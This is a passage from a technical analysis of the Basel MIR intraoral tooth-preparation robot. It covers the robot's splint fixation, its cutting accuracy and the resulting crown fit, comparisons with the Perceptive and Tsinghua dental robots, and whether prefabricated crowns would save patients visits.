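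Yuan and Lyu still listed the restriction to shoulderless crowns as unsolved in 2019, three years after the main experiment. They also wrote that the system had incomplete safety measures and could not yet show the operator what was happening. According to *The evolution of robotics*, the team later proposed a similar laser robot for preparing the holes that hold implants.

### What is new about MIR

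Robots that drive a bur have been attached to the teeth before. In *First in-human intervention using a semi-automated robot for tooth restorative treatment*, Ciriello, Gallucci and colleagues (2025) used a custom clamp to connect the teeth to a robot arm outside the mouth. Perceptive Technologies, the American company that made the arm, employs four of the six authors.

Unlike the Beijing and Perceptive robots, MIR combines a mechanical bur with a moving mechanism small enough to sit in the mouth. Only its motors and control system stay outside. The Beijing robot had no bur, and its focal length was 175 mm, so its focusing lens must have been well outside the mouth. Perceptive's robot has a bur, but the arm that moves it stands beside the patient, with a suspension system to carry the arm's weight.

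Because the robot is fixed to the teeth, only a splint and a small, stiff mechanism connect the tooth to the bur. There is no long arm to bend or to hang from the teeth, but the splint has to carry both the robot's weight and the cutting force in a very small space.

### Mouths that are hard to fix a robot to

The Basel team has not reported any test of how firmly the splint holds, and ADA News lists none among the paper's experiments. The most relevant measurement is the cutting force of less than 5 newtons, because the splint must resist it.

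The study by Ciriello and colleagues is the best available guide to the likely problems because it took place in real mouths. It also allows a rough estimate of how much error a clamp introduces. When the researchers compared only the shape of the six prepared teeth with the plan, the typical deviation (the root mean square, which gives more weight to large errors) averaged 0.039 mm. When they lined up the scans by the neighbouring teeth, to include errors of position, it averaged 0.092 mm. If the two kinds of error are independent, the cut was out of place by about 0.08 mm, which is small but twice the error in shape.

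Loose teeth are the most obvious difficulty. When the bur pushes the target tooth one way, the robot pushes the splint and the teeth under it the other way with equal force. If the target tooth or the splinted teeth move, the bur is no longer in its planned position. Ciriello and colleagues excluded patients with moderate to severe gum disease, which loosens teeth. MIR's resin and ceramic test pieces had no ligaments, so tests on them could not show this effect.

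A splint also needs sound teeth to sit on. Perceptive's clamp had to hold at least three teeth, none with untreated decay. Perceptive's study excluded patients whose target tooth overlapped its neighbour or had more than one neighbour missing. It also excluded anyone with an existing crown, bridge, veneer, inlay, onlay or implant in the same quarter of the mouth. Many people who need a crown already have one nearby, so restrictions like these could rule out many of the intended patients. MIR's splint may have looser requirements, but its developers haven't published any such criteria.

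The last molar in the row presents a particular problem because it has no tooth behind it. Part of the splint might then have to project from the teeth in front, like a diving board, and it would bend under load. For a simple projecting strip, the deflection at the free end is

force × length³ ÷ (3 × stiffness of the material × *I*), where *I* = width × thickness³ ÷ 12.

A plastic strip 20 mm long, 10 mm wide and 3 mm thick, held at one end, would bend by 0.30 mm at the other end under a force of 5 newtons. This assumes a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per square millimetre, which is plausible for a printed resin. A strip 5 mm thick would bend by 0.06 mm. Basel's splint may have a quite different shape and material, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the problem. A thick splint would probably be stiff enough, but a robot 27.6 mm tall leaves little room for one.

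The cheek can also get in the way. Ciriello and colleagues enrolled seven patients but had to withdraw one because they could not fit the clamp without touching the cheek. MIR is 26.4 mm wide and a molar is about 10 mm across, so a robot centred over the tooth extends about 8 mm beyond it towards both the cheek and the tongue.

Finally, the mouth has to stay open. Perceptive's patients had to be able to open at least 45 mm at the front teeth and hold that for up to 20 minutes. MIR's developers haven't said how long a complete preparation would take. If a tired patient starts to close, the opposing teeth will press on the robot, and a bite is many times stronger than the 5-newton cutting force. A bite block could prevent this. Yuan and colleagues wanted a quick-release connector for their laser robot so the operator could detach it in an emergency, and a robot that fills most of the mouth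 would need one at least as much.

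## How accurately it cuts, and what the tests measured

For the prefabricated crown that the University of Basel has in mind, MIR has to cut the tooth to within roughly 0.1 mm of the planned shape. Its best-documented test result is an average error of just under 0.18 mm, apparently measured in runs where the bur wasn't cutting anything.

### Positioning error, repeatability and surface deviation

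Positioning error is the distance between where the tool should be and where it is. Engineers send the robot to a series of points, measure where the tool ends up, and usually report the average error and the largest one.

Repeatability is how closely the tool returns to the same place each time it receives the same command, even if that place is wrong. A robot that always stops 0.15 mm too far to the left is inaccurate but repeatable. Calibration can largely correct this kind of error, because engineers can measure it once and then shift every command 0.15 mm to the right. Calibration can't correct random scatter, because nobody can predict the direction of the next error.

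Surface deviation is the distance between the planned tooth surface and the surface the bur cut. Researchers scan the ground tooth, align the scan with the digital plan and measure the deviation at many points. This is the most useful measure for a crown, because a crown has to fit the surface rather than the path of the tool.

There is no simple conversion from positioning error to surface deviation, because the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Suppose a robot carries its bur round a tooth in a circle and is 0.18 mm out of position the whole way. That could mean several things:

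- The circle is too large, so the stump comes out 0.18 mm too wide all the way round.
- The circle has the right size but its centre is off by 0.18 mm, so the stump has the right shape in the wrong place.
- The bur is on the right circle but 0.18 mm behind schedule, so the stump comes out exactly as planned.

The average positioning error is the same in every case. A real path probably contains all of these errors, in proportions that can't be determined from the average.

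### The tests on resin and ceramic

The Basel group had MIR follow circular paths, both without grinding and while grinding resin tooth models and a hybrid ceramic, a dental material that combines ceramic with plastic. A circle is a sensible test because the robot has to go round the tooth to shape its walls. Following a circle also makes each motor involved reverse at least twice per lap, which exposes any backlash.

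MIR ran under open-loop control, so it carried out its commands without measuring where the bur had gone. Encoders about 30 cm from the bur confirmed that the motors had turned as far as commanded, but nothing checked for errors between the motors and the tip of the bur. Under closed-loop control, a sensor measures the tool's position during the movement and the controller corrects any deviation from the commanded position.

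HotHardware reports an average positioning error below 0.18 mm, a largest error of 0.47 mm, and a deviation of 0.087 mm in path consistency, without identifying which tests produced them. ADA News links the low average positioning error to the runs without grinding. It also reports low deviations from the planned ground surfaces but gives no figure.

The 0.18 mm figure was most likely measured with the bur moving through air. The 0.47 mm probably comes from the same runs, and the 0.087 mm is presumably the robot's repeatability. Neither article gives the number of runs. This omission matters most for the largest error, which tends to grow as engineers measure more points.

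In the Basel announcement, Jacobs writes that the positional error was less than 0.2 mm. That figure must also be an average, not an upper limit, because the largest error was more than twice as large. Dental Tribune's interviewer went further and put the accuracy "in the micrometre range", but an error of 0.18 mm is 180 micrometres.

The repeatability figure allows a rough estimate of how much of the error calibration could remove. If 0.087 mm is the scatter between laps, and if it comes from the same runs as the average error, the part that stays the same on every lap is about

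√(0.18² − 0.087²) ≈ 0.16 mm.

Most of the error would then be constant. Constant errors have causes that engineers can find, such as a part slightly longer than its drawing, and could fix in the next prototype. The estimate depends on its assumptions, though, and HotHardware doesn't explain how the researchers defined consistency.

MIR's average and largest errors are both about 2.6 times those that Eugster and colleagues measured for the Basel laboratory's earlier laser robot. MIR is about 2.5 times as long as the laser robot's body, and some increase in error with size is expected because the same looseness in a joint moves the end of a longer arm further. The tests differed too much to support further conclusions.

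The laboratory was still working on MIR's control system late in 2025. The University of Basel offered a master's project starting that December, *Control of a miniature intraoral robot and evaluation of its positioning accuracy*, to develop a controller that would make the robot follow a path accurately. The student would define the requirements, build and test the controller in simulation, then measure the real robot against the requirements. It isn't clear whether the published figures include this work. If they don't, better control alone might improve them.

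Other dental robots also have trouble with unmeasured movement. *RobOralScan* (2026) describes a robot that moves an intraoral scanner around the teeth by itself. Its software adds each new picture to the model using the scanner's commanded position, so the picture goes in the wrong place if the robot doesn't move exactly as commanded. The developers have not yet tried the robot in a human mouth, and they leave closed-loop correction to future work. If an error distorts the digital model, the robot can scan again, but MIR can't restore tooth that it removes by mistake.

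### What grinding adds

When the bur touches the tooth, the tooth pushes back and the robot's frame shifts by a distance equal to the force divided by the frame's stiffness. To keep the bur within 0.05 mm of its path under a cutting force of 5 newtons, the robot and everything holding it would need a combined stiffness of at least 100 newtons per millimetre.

This error also tends to leave the stump too wide, which is worse for a prefabricated crown than too narrow. When a bur grinds a wall, the wall usually pushes it outwards, away from the tooth, so the bur leaves some material behind. Machinists often deal with this by making a final pass that removes very little, so the force is small and the tool bends less.

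The cutting force would be less predictable in a natural tooth than in a uniform test block, because the load changes as the bur passes from hard enamel into softer dentine, and perhaps into an old filling.

### Jung's reservations

Jung has described the results more cautiously than much of the press has. He told Dental Tribune that the prototype was meant to show that the concept is feasible, and that the measurements "give an indication of the system's potential". He named two sources of error besides the missing sensors.

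One possible source of error is the centring, which the researchers did by hand. If they were 0.2 mm off, the bur would take 0.2 mm too much from one side and leave 0.2 mm too much on the other, though the stump could still have the right shape.

The other is the incomplete modelling of the bur's position and angle. The effect depends on how the bur is off:

- If it sits too far to one side, the whole cut moves sideways.
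- If it sticks out further than the software assumes, the top and the finish line come out too low.
- If it leans, one wall becomes steeper and the opposite wall shallower.

If MIR's two burs have different errors, the top of the stump will be misplaced relative to the sides, and shifting the whole cut could not correct both errors.

For these reasons Jung says that the measurements don't yet allow a direct comparison with preparation by hand or with other robots. In the veneer study by Otani and colleagues, the clinician deviated from the plan by 0.112 mm on average, measured on the ground surface, whereas MIR's figure of 0.18 mm appears to have been measured on a path through air. A fair test would have dentists and the robot prepare identical teeth to the same plan, with the same scanner and the same method of lining up the scans. Even then, dentists would be trying to match a planned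 shape, which they rarely need to do because the crown is ordinarily made to fit the prepared tooth.

### How far a crown would stop short

An error of a few tenths of a millimetre matters because the walls of a prepared tooth are steep. The inside of the crown is shaped to fit the planned stump, with a small gap for cement. If the real stump is wider than planned, the crown jams before it is fully seated.

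Let *d* be the extra width left on each side, *s* the planned cement gap on each side, and *t* the taper. At a height *h* above its proper position, the crown has more room than it will have when seated, because the stump is narrower towards the top. The slope adds *h* × tan *t* on each side. The crown stops when all the room has gone, that is, when *s* + *h* × tan *t* = *d*. So it stops short by

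*h* = (*d* − *s*) ÷ tan *t*.

If a stump is 0.18 mm too wide on each side, with a cement gap of 0.08 mm and a taper of 6 degrees, the crown stops about 0.95 mm too high. The cement gap absorbs the first 0.08 mm of the error, and the slope multiplies the remaining 0.1 mm by nine and a half. A dentist could not cement the crown there, because it would stand nearly a millimetre above the other teeth and leave an open gap of the same size around its edge.

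The limit that dental researchers most often quote for the gap at a crown's margin is 0.12 mm. It comes from *The estimation of cement film thickness by an in vivo technique* (1971), for which McLean and von Fraunhofer studied the cement under more than a thousand restorations. It is a rule of thumb for comparison, not a threshold at which crowns suddenly start to fail. The table shows how far the crown stops short for three errors and three tapers, with a cement gap of 0.08 mm throughout. The widest taper is the average that Abdulla and colleagues found in Dubai.

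| Extra width on each side | Taper 6° | Taper 10° | Taper 14.3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 mm | 0.07 mm | 0.04 mm | 0.03 mm |
| 0.12 mm | 0.38 mm | 0.23 mm | 0.16 mm |
| 0.18 mm | 0.95 mm | 0.57 mm | 0.39 mm |

Only the top row stays within 0.12 mm. At a taper of 6 degrees, the stump can be at most 0.093 mm too wide on each side, which is hardly more than the cement gap. A wider taper reduces the lift but raises this tolerance only slightly, to 0.11 mm at 14.3 degrees, and it removes more healthy tooth.

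The top row uses MIR's apparent repeatability, a scatter of 0.087 mm. If calibration removed all of the constant error and left only this scatter, a crown might just fit. But there would be almost no margin for errors in the scan or the crown, and some parts of the wall would be off by more than 0.087 mm.

The calculation assumes the stump is too wide by the same amount everywhere, which is the worst case for a given error. A real error is more likely to leave a high spot on one side, where the crown would catch and perhaps tilt. The dentist could find the spot and grind it down, which is a normal part of fitting a crown but means finishing the robot's work by hand.

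Errors on the top of the stump or at the finish line matter less, because the slope doesn't multiply them. If the finish line is 0.1 mm too high, the crown sits 0.1 mm too high.

If the stump is too narrow, the crown still goes all the way down, but the cement is thicker and some tooth is lost. If MIR cut 0.18 mm too deep on each side, the cement on the walls would be 0.26 mm thick instead of 0.08 mm. The designers could choose a larger cement gap so that the crown seats even when the stump is too wide. At a taper of 6 degrees, a stump 0.18 mm too wide would need a gap of about 0.17 mm. But they can't know in advance which way the error will go, and with that gap a cut 0.18 mm too deep would leave 0.35 mm of cement.

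### The right shape in the wrong place

If the whole preparation is 0.18 mm off to one side, its shape is still right, so the crown fits over it but is also 0.18 mm off. A crown shifted towards a neighbouring tooth may be too tight on that side, or may not go down at all until the dentist polishes it. On the other side it leaves a gap where food can collect.

A sideways shift also worsens the margin, even though the crown can still fit the stump perfectly. The designer shaped the crown to run smoothly into the part of the tooth below the finish line. That part hasn't moved, so the crown's edge overhangs the tooth on one side and leaves a narrow ledge exposed on the other.

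A robot from Tsinghua University in Beijing shows how large the difference between shape and position can be. In *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments*, published in August 2026, the robot used an industrial arm and optical tracking to prepare one molar in a phantom head for a full crown.

The robot's software plans the path by pushing a virtual bur towards the planned surface from all directions until it touches. On a wall, this puts the centre of the bur one radius outside the surface, which was 0.5 mm for the robot's cylindrical bur. The result therefore depends on the bur's true size. If wear had reduced the radius by 0.05 mm, the wall would have come out 0.05 mm too wide. The same must be true of any robot that cuts with the side of a bur, including MIR.

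The software keeps the bur at one angle to the tooth throughout. It picks the angle that lets the bur reach as much of the planned surface as possible without cutting under it, which is close to the direction in which the crown will slide on. A roughing stage first removes most of the material in layers, from the top down. The bur then follows the exact path round the sides, from the finish line up, and shapes the chewing surface in a spiral. The planned path for a molar took 28.4 minutes at deliberately cautious speeds of 0.4 to 1.5 mm per second.

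After the grinding, the researchers scanned the teeth again and compared the molar with the plan. At points all over the planned surface, they measured the distance to the nearest part of the real surface, counting material left behind as positive and material wrongly removed as negative. They did this once with the scans lined up by the other teeth, which the robot had not touched, and once after sliding and turning the scan of the prepared tooth until it matched the plan as closely as possible (a best fit).

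| Deviation from the plan | Aligned on the other teeth | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root mean square) | 0.321 mm | 0.117 mm |
| 90% of points within | 0.561 mm | 0.210 mm |
| Most material left behind | 0.757 mm | 0.245 mm |
| Most material wrongly removed | 0.511 mm | 0.423 mm |

Both columns describe the same cut on the same tooth. The best fit removes any position error, so 0.117 mm measures only the shape error. The 0.321 mm from alignment on the other teeth includes both. If the two errors are independent, position error contributes √(0.321² − 0.117²), or about 0.30 mm.

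The preparation may have shifted further than the typical wall deviation of 0.30 mm. When a round stump shifts sideways, the walls facing the direction of the shift are off by the full amount, while the walls alongside it hardly deviate. If the shift was purely sideways, a typical deviation of 0.30 mm would correspond to a movement of about 0.42 mm. Most of this presumably comes from errors in registering the arm to the tooth, and the researchers list better registration among their next tasks.

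Some of the shape error was deliberate. Where a neighbouring tooth stood close, the software let the bur cut into the planned stump rather than risk damaging the neighbour. This probably explains part of the 0.423 mm error that remains even in the best fit. Because the robot cut in layers, it also left fine steps on the walls. The scanner could not resolve these clearly, so the true surface is rougher than the table shows.

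*Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments* calls the best-fit result clinically acceptable without citing a limit. This judgment seems reasonable for a crown that a laboratory makes from a scan of the finished stump. It is doubtful for a prefabricated crown, because in places the bur left up to 0.245 mm too much material, about three times the cement gap assumed above. The position error would also carry over to a prefabricated crown. The result comes from a single plastic tooth.

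The alignment will matter just as much for MIR's ground surfaces. A best fit would hide the error from centring the robot by hand, while an alignment on fixed reference points would include it. A deviation of 0.1 mm would therefore be impressive with fixed reference points, but much less so with a best fit.

### What sensors, a camera and a bite block would correct

The researchers plan to put position sensors and a camera into MIR. According to Nyfeler, these should let the robot follow the drill's position in real time and correct errors while it is grinding. For example, if the bur should be at 5.00 mm but a sensor measures it at 5.12 mm because a shaft has twisted, the controller would turn the motor until the sensor reads 5.00 mm. It could do this without identifying the cause of the error.

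The correction would not have to be especially fast, because MIR moves with the jaw and doesn't have to compensate for a patient's sudden movements. At 1 mm per second, a speed within the Tsinghua robot's range, the bur would travel only 0.01 mm between checks if a controller checked its position a hundred times a second.

Finding room for the sensors will probably be harder, as it was in the laser robot. Jacobs reports that the team wants to add them and the camera without making MIR larger.

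Sensors would correct only the errors they can detect, and a sensor in a robot joint can't detect a bent bur. The developers haven't explained where the sensors will go or what the camera will look at, so the right-hand column of this table is partly guesswork.

| Source of error | What could correct it |
|---|---|
| Twist and looseness between the motors and the robot's joints | Position sensors |
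| Robot off-centre on the tooth | Bite block |
| Bur mounted too long, too short or at an angle | Measuring each bur after fitting it |
| Frame or bur bending under load | A stiffer frame and a light final pass; joint sensors would miss most of it |
| Worn bur | Measuring or replacing the bur |
| Splint not fully seated | Camera, if it can see both the robot and the tooth |
| Tooth moving in its socket | Camera, perhaps |
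| Errors in the first scan or in the crown | None of the planned parts |

The "smart bite block" that Jung describes would replace centring by hand, so it would improve the position of the cut more than its shape. By the calculation above, it would help put the crown in the right place but would do little to help a tight crown seat fully. To fix a tight fit, the robot needs the position sensors and an exact measurement of the bur.

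A camera could in principle detect the widest range of errors, because it could compare the bur with the tooth directly. It would have to do this to within a tenth of a millimetre or better, through water spray and debris, and with the bur hiding part of the surface. Jacobs writes only that the sensors and camera will monitor the robot's position and the progress of the treatment. Checking that the top of the tooth is finished before the bur moves on to the sides would be much easier than measuring a side wall.

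The sensors also help after a power cut, when Rauter says MIR "would know where it is and where it needs to continue". Many motor encoders only count steps from a starting point, and they lose the count when the power fails. The flexible shafts can also untwist once the motors stop holding them, which moves the bur. An absolute position sensor at the joint gives the right reading as soon as the power returns. To resume cutting, the robot would also need a stored record of its progress, and the splint must not have moved.

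The developers have not publicly stated a target for accuracy. HotHardware expects future versions to stay "well below the 0.2mm mark", but the prototype's average error is already below that. Jung expects the changes to support a prefabricated crown with "a clinically perfect fit". By the calculation above, that would require MIR to keep the walls within about 0.09 mm of the plan while grinding, roughly half its current average error.

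Closed-loop control also can't undo a cut that is 0.1 mm too deep, although another pass can correct a wall left 0.1 mm too wide. It would therefore make sense for the robot to stop slightly short of the planned surface, let the dentist scan the tooth, and then finish the cut. The scan would show errors that the robot's own sensors miss, for example those caused by a worn bur. However, the dentist would probably have to remove the robot to scan the tooth and then put it back in exactly the same place.

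## Whether it would save the patient a visit

MIR can save a visit only if the final crown is ready when the robot finishes grinding. In the plan that Jacobs describes, the dentist scans the tooth at the first appointment, plans the cut and orders the crown straight away, instead of grinding first and ordering afterwards. The plan rests on four assumptions:

1. A technician can design the crown before the dentist or robot grinds the tooth.
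2. The robot cuts closely enough to the plan for that crown to fit.
3. Nothing the dentist finds during treatment changes the plan.
4. The dentist can take the scan at the check-up, so that it doesn't need an appointment of its own.

Designing a crown in advance is already practical, and an American robot has cut patients' teeth accurately enough for such crowns to fit. Decay is the bigger problem, because the dentist has to remove it at some point and can't be sure beforehand how far it goes. MIR would also compete with in-house milling machines, which already let dentists grind a tooth and fit the crown in one visit.

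### Designing the crown first

The outside of a crown has to suit the neighbouring teeth and the bite, and the inside has to fit the stump. The outside is easier to design before grinding, because the natural tooth is still there to copy. If a corner has broken off, the technician reconstructs it from the other teeth, as for any crown. The technician designs the inside to match the planned stump.

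An ordinary scanner records only what its camera can see, so it misses any part of the tooth below the gum. In conventional treatment, the dentist can push the gum aside and record the finish line after cutting it. Designing the crown in advance requires already knowing the tooth's shape there, so a prefabricated crown is easiest to plan with a finish line above the gum. The scan doesn't show the pulp either. Jung told Dental Tribune that the long-term aim is to plan from X-ray data as well as scans.

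Colour could be a problem too. Some ceramics let light through, so a dark stump can show through the crown. A dentist who has already ground the tooth can tell the laboratory what colour the stump is, but for a prefabricated crown the technician would have to guess the colour or choose a more opaque ceramic.

In return, Jung says, both the dentist and the patient could evaluate the final restoration before the grinding starts. This is an advantage because grinding is irreversible. A patient who dislikes the planned shape of a front tooth could still ask for another shape or decide against the treatment.

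### Perceptive's first patients

The best evidence that a prefabricated crown can fit comes from Perceptive's robot, the arm that a clamp connects to the patient's teeth. Ciriello and colleagues tested it at a dental clinic in Barranquilla, Colombia, on people who needed a crown on an upper back tooth. The treatment went as follows:

1. At the first visit, the dentist examined the patient and scanned the teeth. The team simulated the finished preparation from the scan, and the dentist approved it.
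2. Between visits, the team 3D-printed an insert to fit the clamp to the patient's teeth and made a zirconia crown to fit the simulated preparation.
3. At the second visit, the dentist numbed the tooth, put on the clamp and attached the robot. A new scan with the clamp in place, combined with the angles of the robot's joints, located the tooth for the robot. After a simulation to check for collisions, the robot ground the tooth.
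4. The dentist scanned the result, tried on the crown, adjusted it where necessary and cemented it.

The patients came back about two weeks later for a check, which was part of the study and not something the method requires.

The clamp fitted six of the seven people enrolled, and the robot prepared a tooth for each of the six. Five went home with their permanent crown. The sixth person's crown fitted only partly at the edge and against the opposing teeth, so the dentist left it in as a temporary one.

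The six preparations deviated from the planned shape by 0.039 mm on average and 0.046 mm at worst, within the goal of 0.12 mm. With the scans aligned on the neighbouring teeth, which measures errors in shape and position together, the deviations ranged from 0.0685 to 0.1097 mm, within the goal of 0.2 mm.

These numbers agree well with the seating calculation in the previous section, in which a crown on steep walls seats properly only if the stump is at most about 0.09 mm too wide on each side. Perceptive's typical shape error is less than half that limit, and most of the crowns went on. MIR's average error of almost 0.18 mm is about twice the limit. The Colombian results therefore show that a robot can cut accurately enough for a prefabricated crown, but not that MIR can.

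Unlike MIR's tests, Perceptive's method uses the robot's joint angles in its software and includes a scan, taken after clamping, that shows where the robot actually sits on the teeth.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence that a robot would save visits. Four of its six authors work for Perceptive, and it had no comparison group. The investigators used their own discretion to rate each crown's fit from 1 to 5. All five permanent crowns scored 4 or 5, but a 4 allowed minor modification, and Ciriello and colleagues don't report how many crowns needed it.

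Six teeth are also too few to establish a success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. Even if only 36% of such crowns fitted in the long run, a study of six would produce five or more successes about one time in forty.

Ciriello and colleagues attribute the poor fit of the sixth crown to a variation in its manufacture, not to the grinding. If they are right, the poor fit doesn't count against the robot's accuracy, but the patient still needed another crown. A prefabricated crown fits only if the scan, design, manufacture and cut are all right, and a fault in any of them can mean the patient has to make the visit that the method was meant to save.

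### Perceptive's robot since the study

Ciriello and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were planning larger controlled trials. Since then, Perceptive's public activity has mostly concerned its scanner, which uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), a method of imaging beneath a surface with infrared light. The company says the scanner can image below the gum line and inside the tooth. If so, it would help with designing crowns in advance, but the Colombian researchers left OCT for future work.

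A registered study, *Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) Based Intraoral Scanner*, covers this scanner, not the robot. Perceptive planned to enrol 70 people from August 2025, and the entry listed the study as not yet recruiting when the company last updated it at the end of July 2025. An investor's undated announcement, Dentistry33's *DIA backs Perceptive to launch a new era of robotic dentistry*, lists the next steps as bringing the scanner to market and developing the robot further.

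Perceptive's robot doesn't appear to be close to approval in the United States. When the company announced its first procedure on a patient in July 2024, Futurism reported that its chief executive, Chris Ciriello, expected Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval to take about five more years. *3 dental technologies earning FDA clearance* (Becker's, 2026) lists two imaging or diagnostic software products and a dental MRI scanner, but nothing from Perceptive. The list comes from a news outlet and may be incomplete, but it is consistent with Ciriello's estimate.

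Perceptive's timeline is a useful indication of how long MIR might take. Perceptive treated its first patient in 2024 and still expected to need about five years, while MIR has not yet ground a natural tooth.

### Who removes the decay

Dentists normally remove the decay and fill the cavity just before they grind the tooth. Jacobs doesn't explain when they would do this if MIR did the grinding. The prototype cuts a planned shape and has no sensor to distinguish decayed dentine from sound dentine. Jung mentions removing decay as a possible later use of the same technology. For now, the dentist would still have to remove the decay, before the scan or between the scan and the grinding.

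If a patient in Perceptive's study needed decay treatment or a build-up, a dentist did this under ordinary care before the patient joined the study and had the tooth scanned. Ciriello and colleagues also excluded anyone whose tooth had an amalgam (metal) filling or an unrepaired fracture. These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but the robot worked only on teeth that a dentist had already made sound, so the study couldn't show how often an unexpected finding would spoil the plan.

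It is safest to remove the decay before the scan, because the dentist has then seen the bottom of the cavity and the scan shows the tooth as the robot will find it. But this takes a separate appointment, unless the dentist has time to do it at the check-up.

Scanning first would save that appointment. The crown could still fit even though the dentist changes the tooth after the scan, because it has to match only the finished stump, and part of the stump can be filling material. The dentist could remove the decay, build the tooth up slightly beyond the planned surface, and let the robot grind tooth and filling together to the planned shape. The Basel team hasn't described such a procedure, but it is geometrically possible.

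What happens next depends on how far the decay has spread:

- If it stays inside the planned stump, the dentist uses more filling material and the crown still fits.
- If it extends below the planned finish line, the edge of the preparation has to move down. The crown is then too short, and the laboratory has to make another.
- If it reaches the pulp, the tooth may need a root canal treatment first, and the crown has to wait.
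- If too little sound tooth remains to hold a filling, the dentist may have to change the whole treatment.

A crack can also change the plan. DrBicuspid's *Perceptive completes study of 1st OCT intraoral scanner* reports that Perceptive's scanner found voids and cracks in patients with sensitive teeth that X-rays and visual examination had missed. Perceptive has an interest in finding fault with X-rays. But if it is even partly right, dentists who plan crowns from today's images will sometimes run into damage they didn't expect, including in the kind of teeth that need crowns.

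These surprises cause less trouble in conventional treatment, because the laboratory makes the crown afterwards. With a prefabricated crown, the dentist may discover the problem only after the crown has been made. It would make sense to remove the decay before attaching the robot, so that the dentist can still cancel the grinding, fill the tooth and order a different crown.

Scanning first also means that if a laboratory takes about two weeks to make the crown, the patient spends those weeks with an untreated cavity. A weakened corner of the tooth could break off in the meantime, and a patient in pain would need treatment sooner. The dentist could put in a temporary filling, but that might mean an extra visit.

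Scanning at the check-up is therefore most promising for teeth without active decay, such as a worn tooth or one with a large old filling that is still sound. It is riskier for a tooth with a deep cavity, Jacobs's opening example, because the decay may go further than expected.

### Counting the visits

The table counts every visit from the check-up where the dentist finds the problem to the one where the patient gets the final crown, assuming everything goes to plan.

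| Type of treatment | Visits, including the check-up | After the check-up | Temporary crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown from a laboratory | 3 | One visit to treat decay and grind, one to fit the crown | Yes |
| Crown milled in the practice | 2 | One visit to treat decay, grind, mill and fit | No |
| MIR, scan at the check-up | 2 | One visit to treat decay, grind and fit | No |
| MIR, decay treated before the scan | 3 | One visit to treat decay and scan, one to grind and fit | No |

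Compared with a laboratory crown, MIR would save a visit only if the dentist could scan the tooth at the check-up. If the decay had to be treated at a separate appointment first, the patient would make as many visits as now. They would still avoid the temporary crown, and the filling and remaining enamel would cover the tooth until the final crown was ready.

The patient would be saved a visit only if the dentist ordered the crown at an appointment before the one in which the tooth is ground, as Jacobs describes. Press accounts have blurred this point. According to TechSpot, a dentist could in theory scan the mouth and order the permanent crown during the appointment in which the tooth is treated. If "treated" means ground, the patient would still have to return for a crown from a laboratory.

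Failures reduce the saving. Suppose that a share *f* of patients need one extra visit because the prefabricated crown doesn't fit or the plan changes. With a scan at the check-up, the average number of visits after the check-up is then

1 + *f*,

compared with 2 for a laboratory crown that goes smoothly. At Perceptive's rate of one failure in six, the average would be 1.17. Even if half the crowns failed, it would be 1.5, so the method can tolerate many failures and still save visits. The cost of the wasted crowns would probably become unacceptable first.

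If the dentist treats the decay at a separate appointment, the average becomes 2 + *f* visits, so any failures make it worse than a laboratory treatment that goes smoothly. Laboratory crowns sometimes have to be sent back too, so a fair comparison would include those failures. But MIR would need to match the laboratories' success rate just to require the same number of visits.

The sixth Colombian patient's crown suggests that a prefabricated crown that doesn't fit well enough to be permanent may still serve as a temporary while the laboratory makes a new one from a scan of the finished stump. The patient would then be at about the same stage as a patient treated conventionally after the first treatment visit.

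### Crowns that already take one visit

Dentists can already provide same-day crowns using machines that mill ceramic restorations beside the dental chair. Werner Mörmann and Marco Brandestini developed the first such system at the University of Zurich in the 1980s. The milling machine works from a scan taken after the dentist has ground the tooth, so the dentist can deal with decay and cracks before the scan and doesn't have to match a planned surface.

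On 4 December 2026, Saraya News published *أنظمة روبوتية تتيح تصنيع وتركيب الأسنان في زيارة واحدة* (roughly, "Robotic systems make it possible to make and fit teeth in one visit"), a headline that might suggest a rival to MIR. Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based newspaper, had published the report three days earlier as *نظم روبوتية تصنع تيجان الأسنان وجسورها في دقائق* (2026), after visiting the Greater New York Dental Meeting, a trade show.

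These machines make crowns and don't touch the patient's teeth. One of them, Voxel Forge, from the South Korean company Robots and Design, carves a crown from a block with two tools that spin at up to 100,000 revolutions per minute. The company took the motors, sensors and control systems from its robots for making computer chips. The dentist still grinds the tooth and then scans it. Software generates a design for the crown, which the dentist approves before the machine starts.

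Voxel Forge usually takes 8 to 15 minutes, according to the company's specifications at the show. Its representative, Nic Richards, put milling in general at 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the size of the piece and the hardness of the material. As Saraya News points out, precise movement inside the machine doesn't guarantee that the crown will fit, because the fit also depends on the scan, the design and the material. With MIR, it also depends on how accurately the robot cuts the tooth.

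Other dentists are refining the one-visit approach without a new machine. *The Microscopic and Digital One-Day-Dentistry Concept* (Shakibaie, 2025) describes using a dental microscope in a digital process to restore a single tooth in one appointment. Its summary appears on the website of Zeiss, which makes such microscopes, so it is better evidence that the method exists than that the microscope improves it.

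Same-day crowns have drawbacks. According to ADA News' *Chairside approach could pave way for same-day dental restorations*, the ceramic resins used for 3D-printed ones may be less durable than permanent zirconia. Zirconia can be milled the same day, but this may rule out some complex designs and increases the risk of cracks. The article describes work on printing all-ceramic zirconia restorations in the practice, which might overcome both limits. If that succeeds, dentists will have less reason to want crowns made in advance.

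For a patient whose dentist owns a milling machine, MIR would not reduce the number of visits. But the crown could come from a laboratory, where a technician has more time and more choice of materials and can, for instance, build up layers of porcelain to match the colour of a front tooth. With MIR, the technician would do this work before the grinding, so the patient would not need a temporary crown.

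Ciriello and colleagues make the same argument for Perceptive's robot, stressing that it could save visits for laboratory crowns as well as for milled ones. But their patients received zirconia crowns of the kind made in the dental practice. A dentist with a milling machine could probably have ground the teeth by hand and treated the same patients in one visit, so the study doesn't yet show that the robot can save a visit for laboratory crowns, which would be its distinctive benefit.

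MIR might also suit practices that don't want to buy and run a milling machine, since the crown would be made elsewhere. But they would have to buy the robot, and they would need a 3D printer, or a laboratory with one, to make the splint. Practices that already mill their own crowns would be best placed if a prefabricated crown didn't fit, because they could scan the stump and mill another while the patient waited.

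### Time in the chair

Jung expects MIR to reduce both the number of appointments and the total time patients spend in the chair. The Basel team hasn't published how long the robot takes to prepare a tooth, so the only figures are for other robots.

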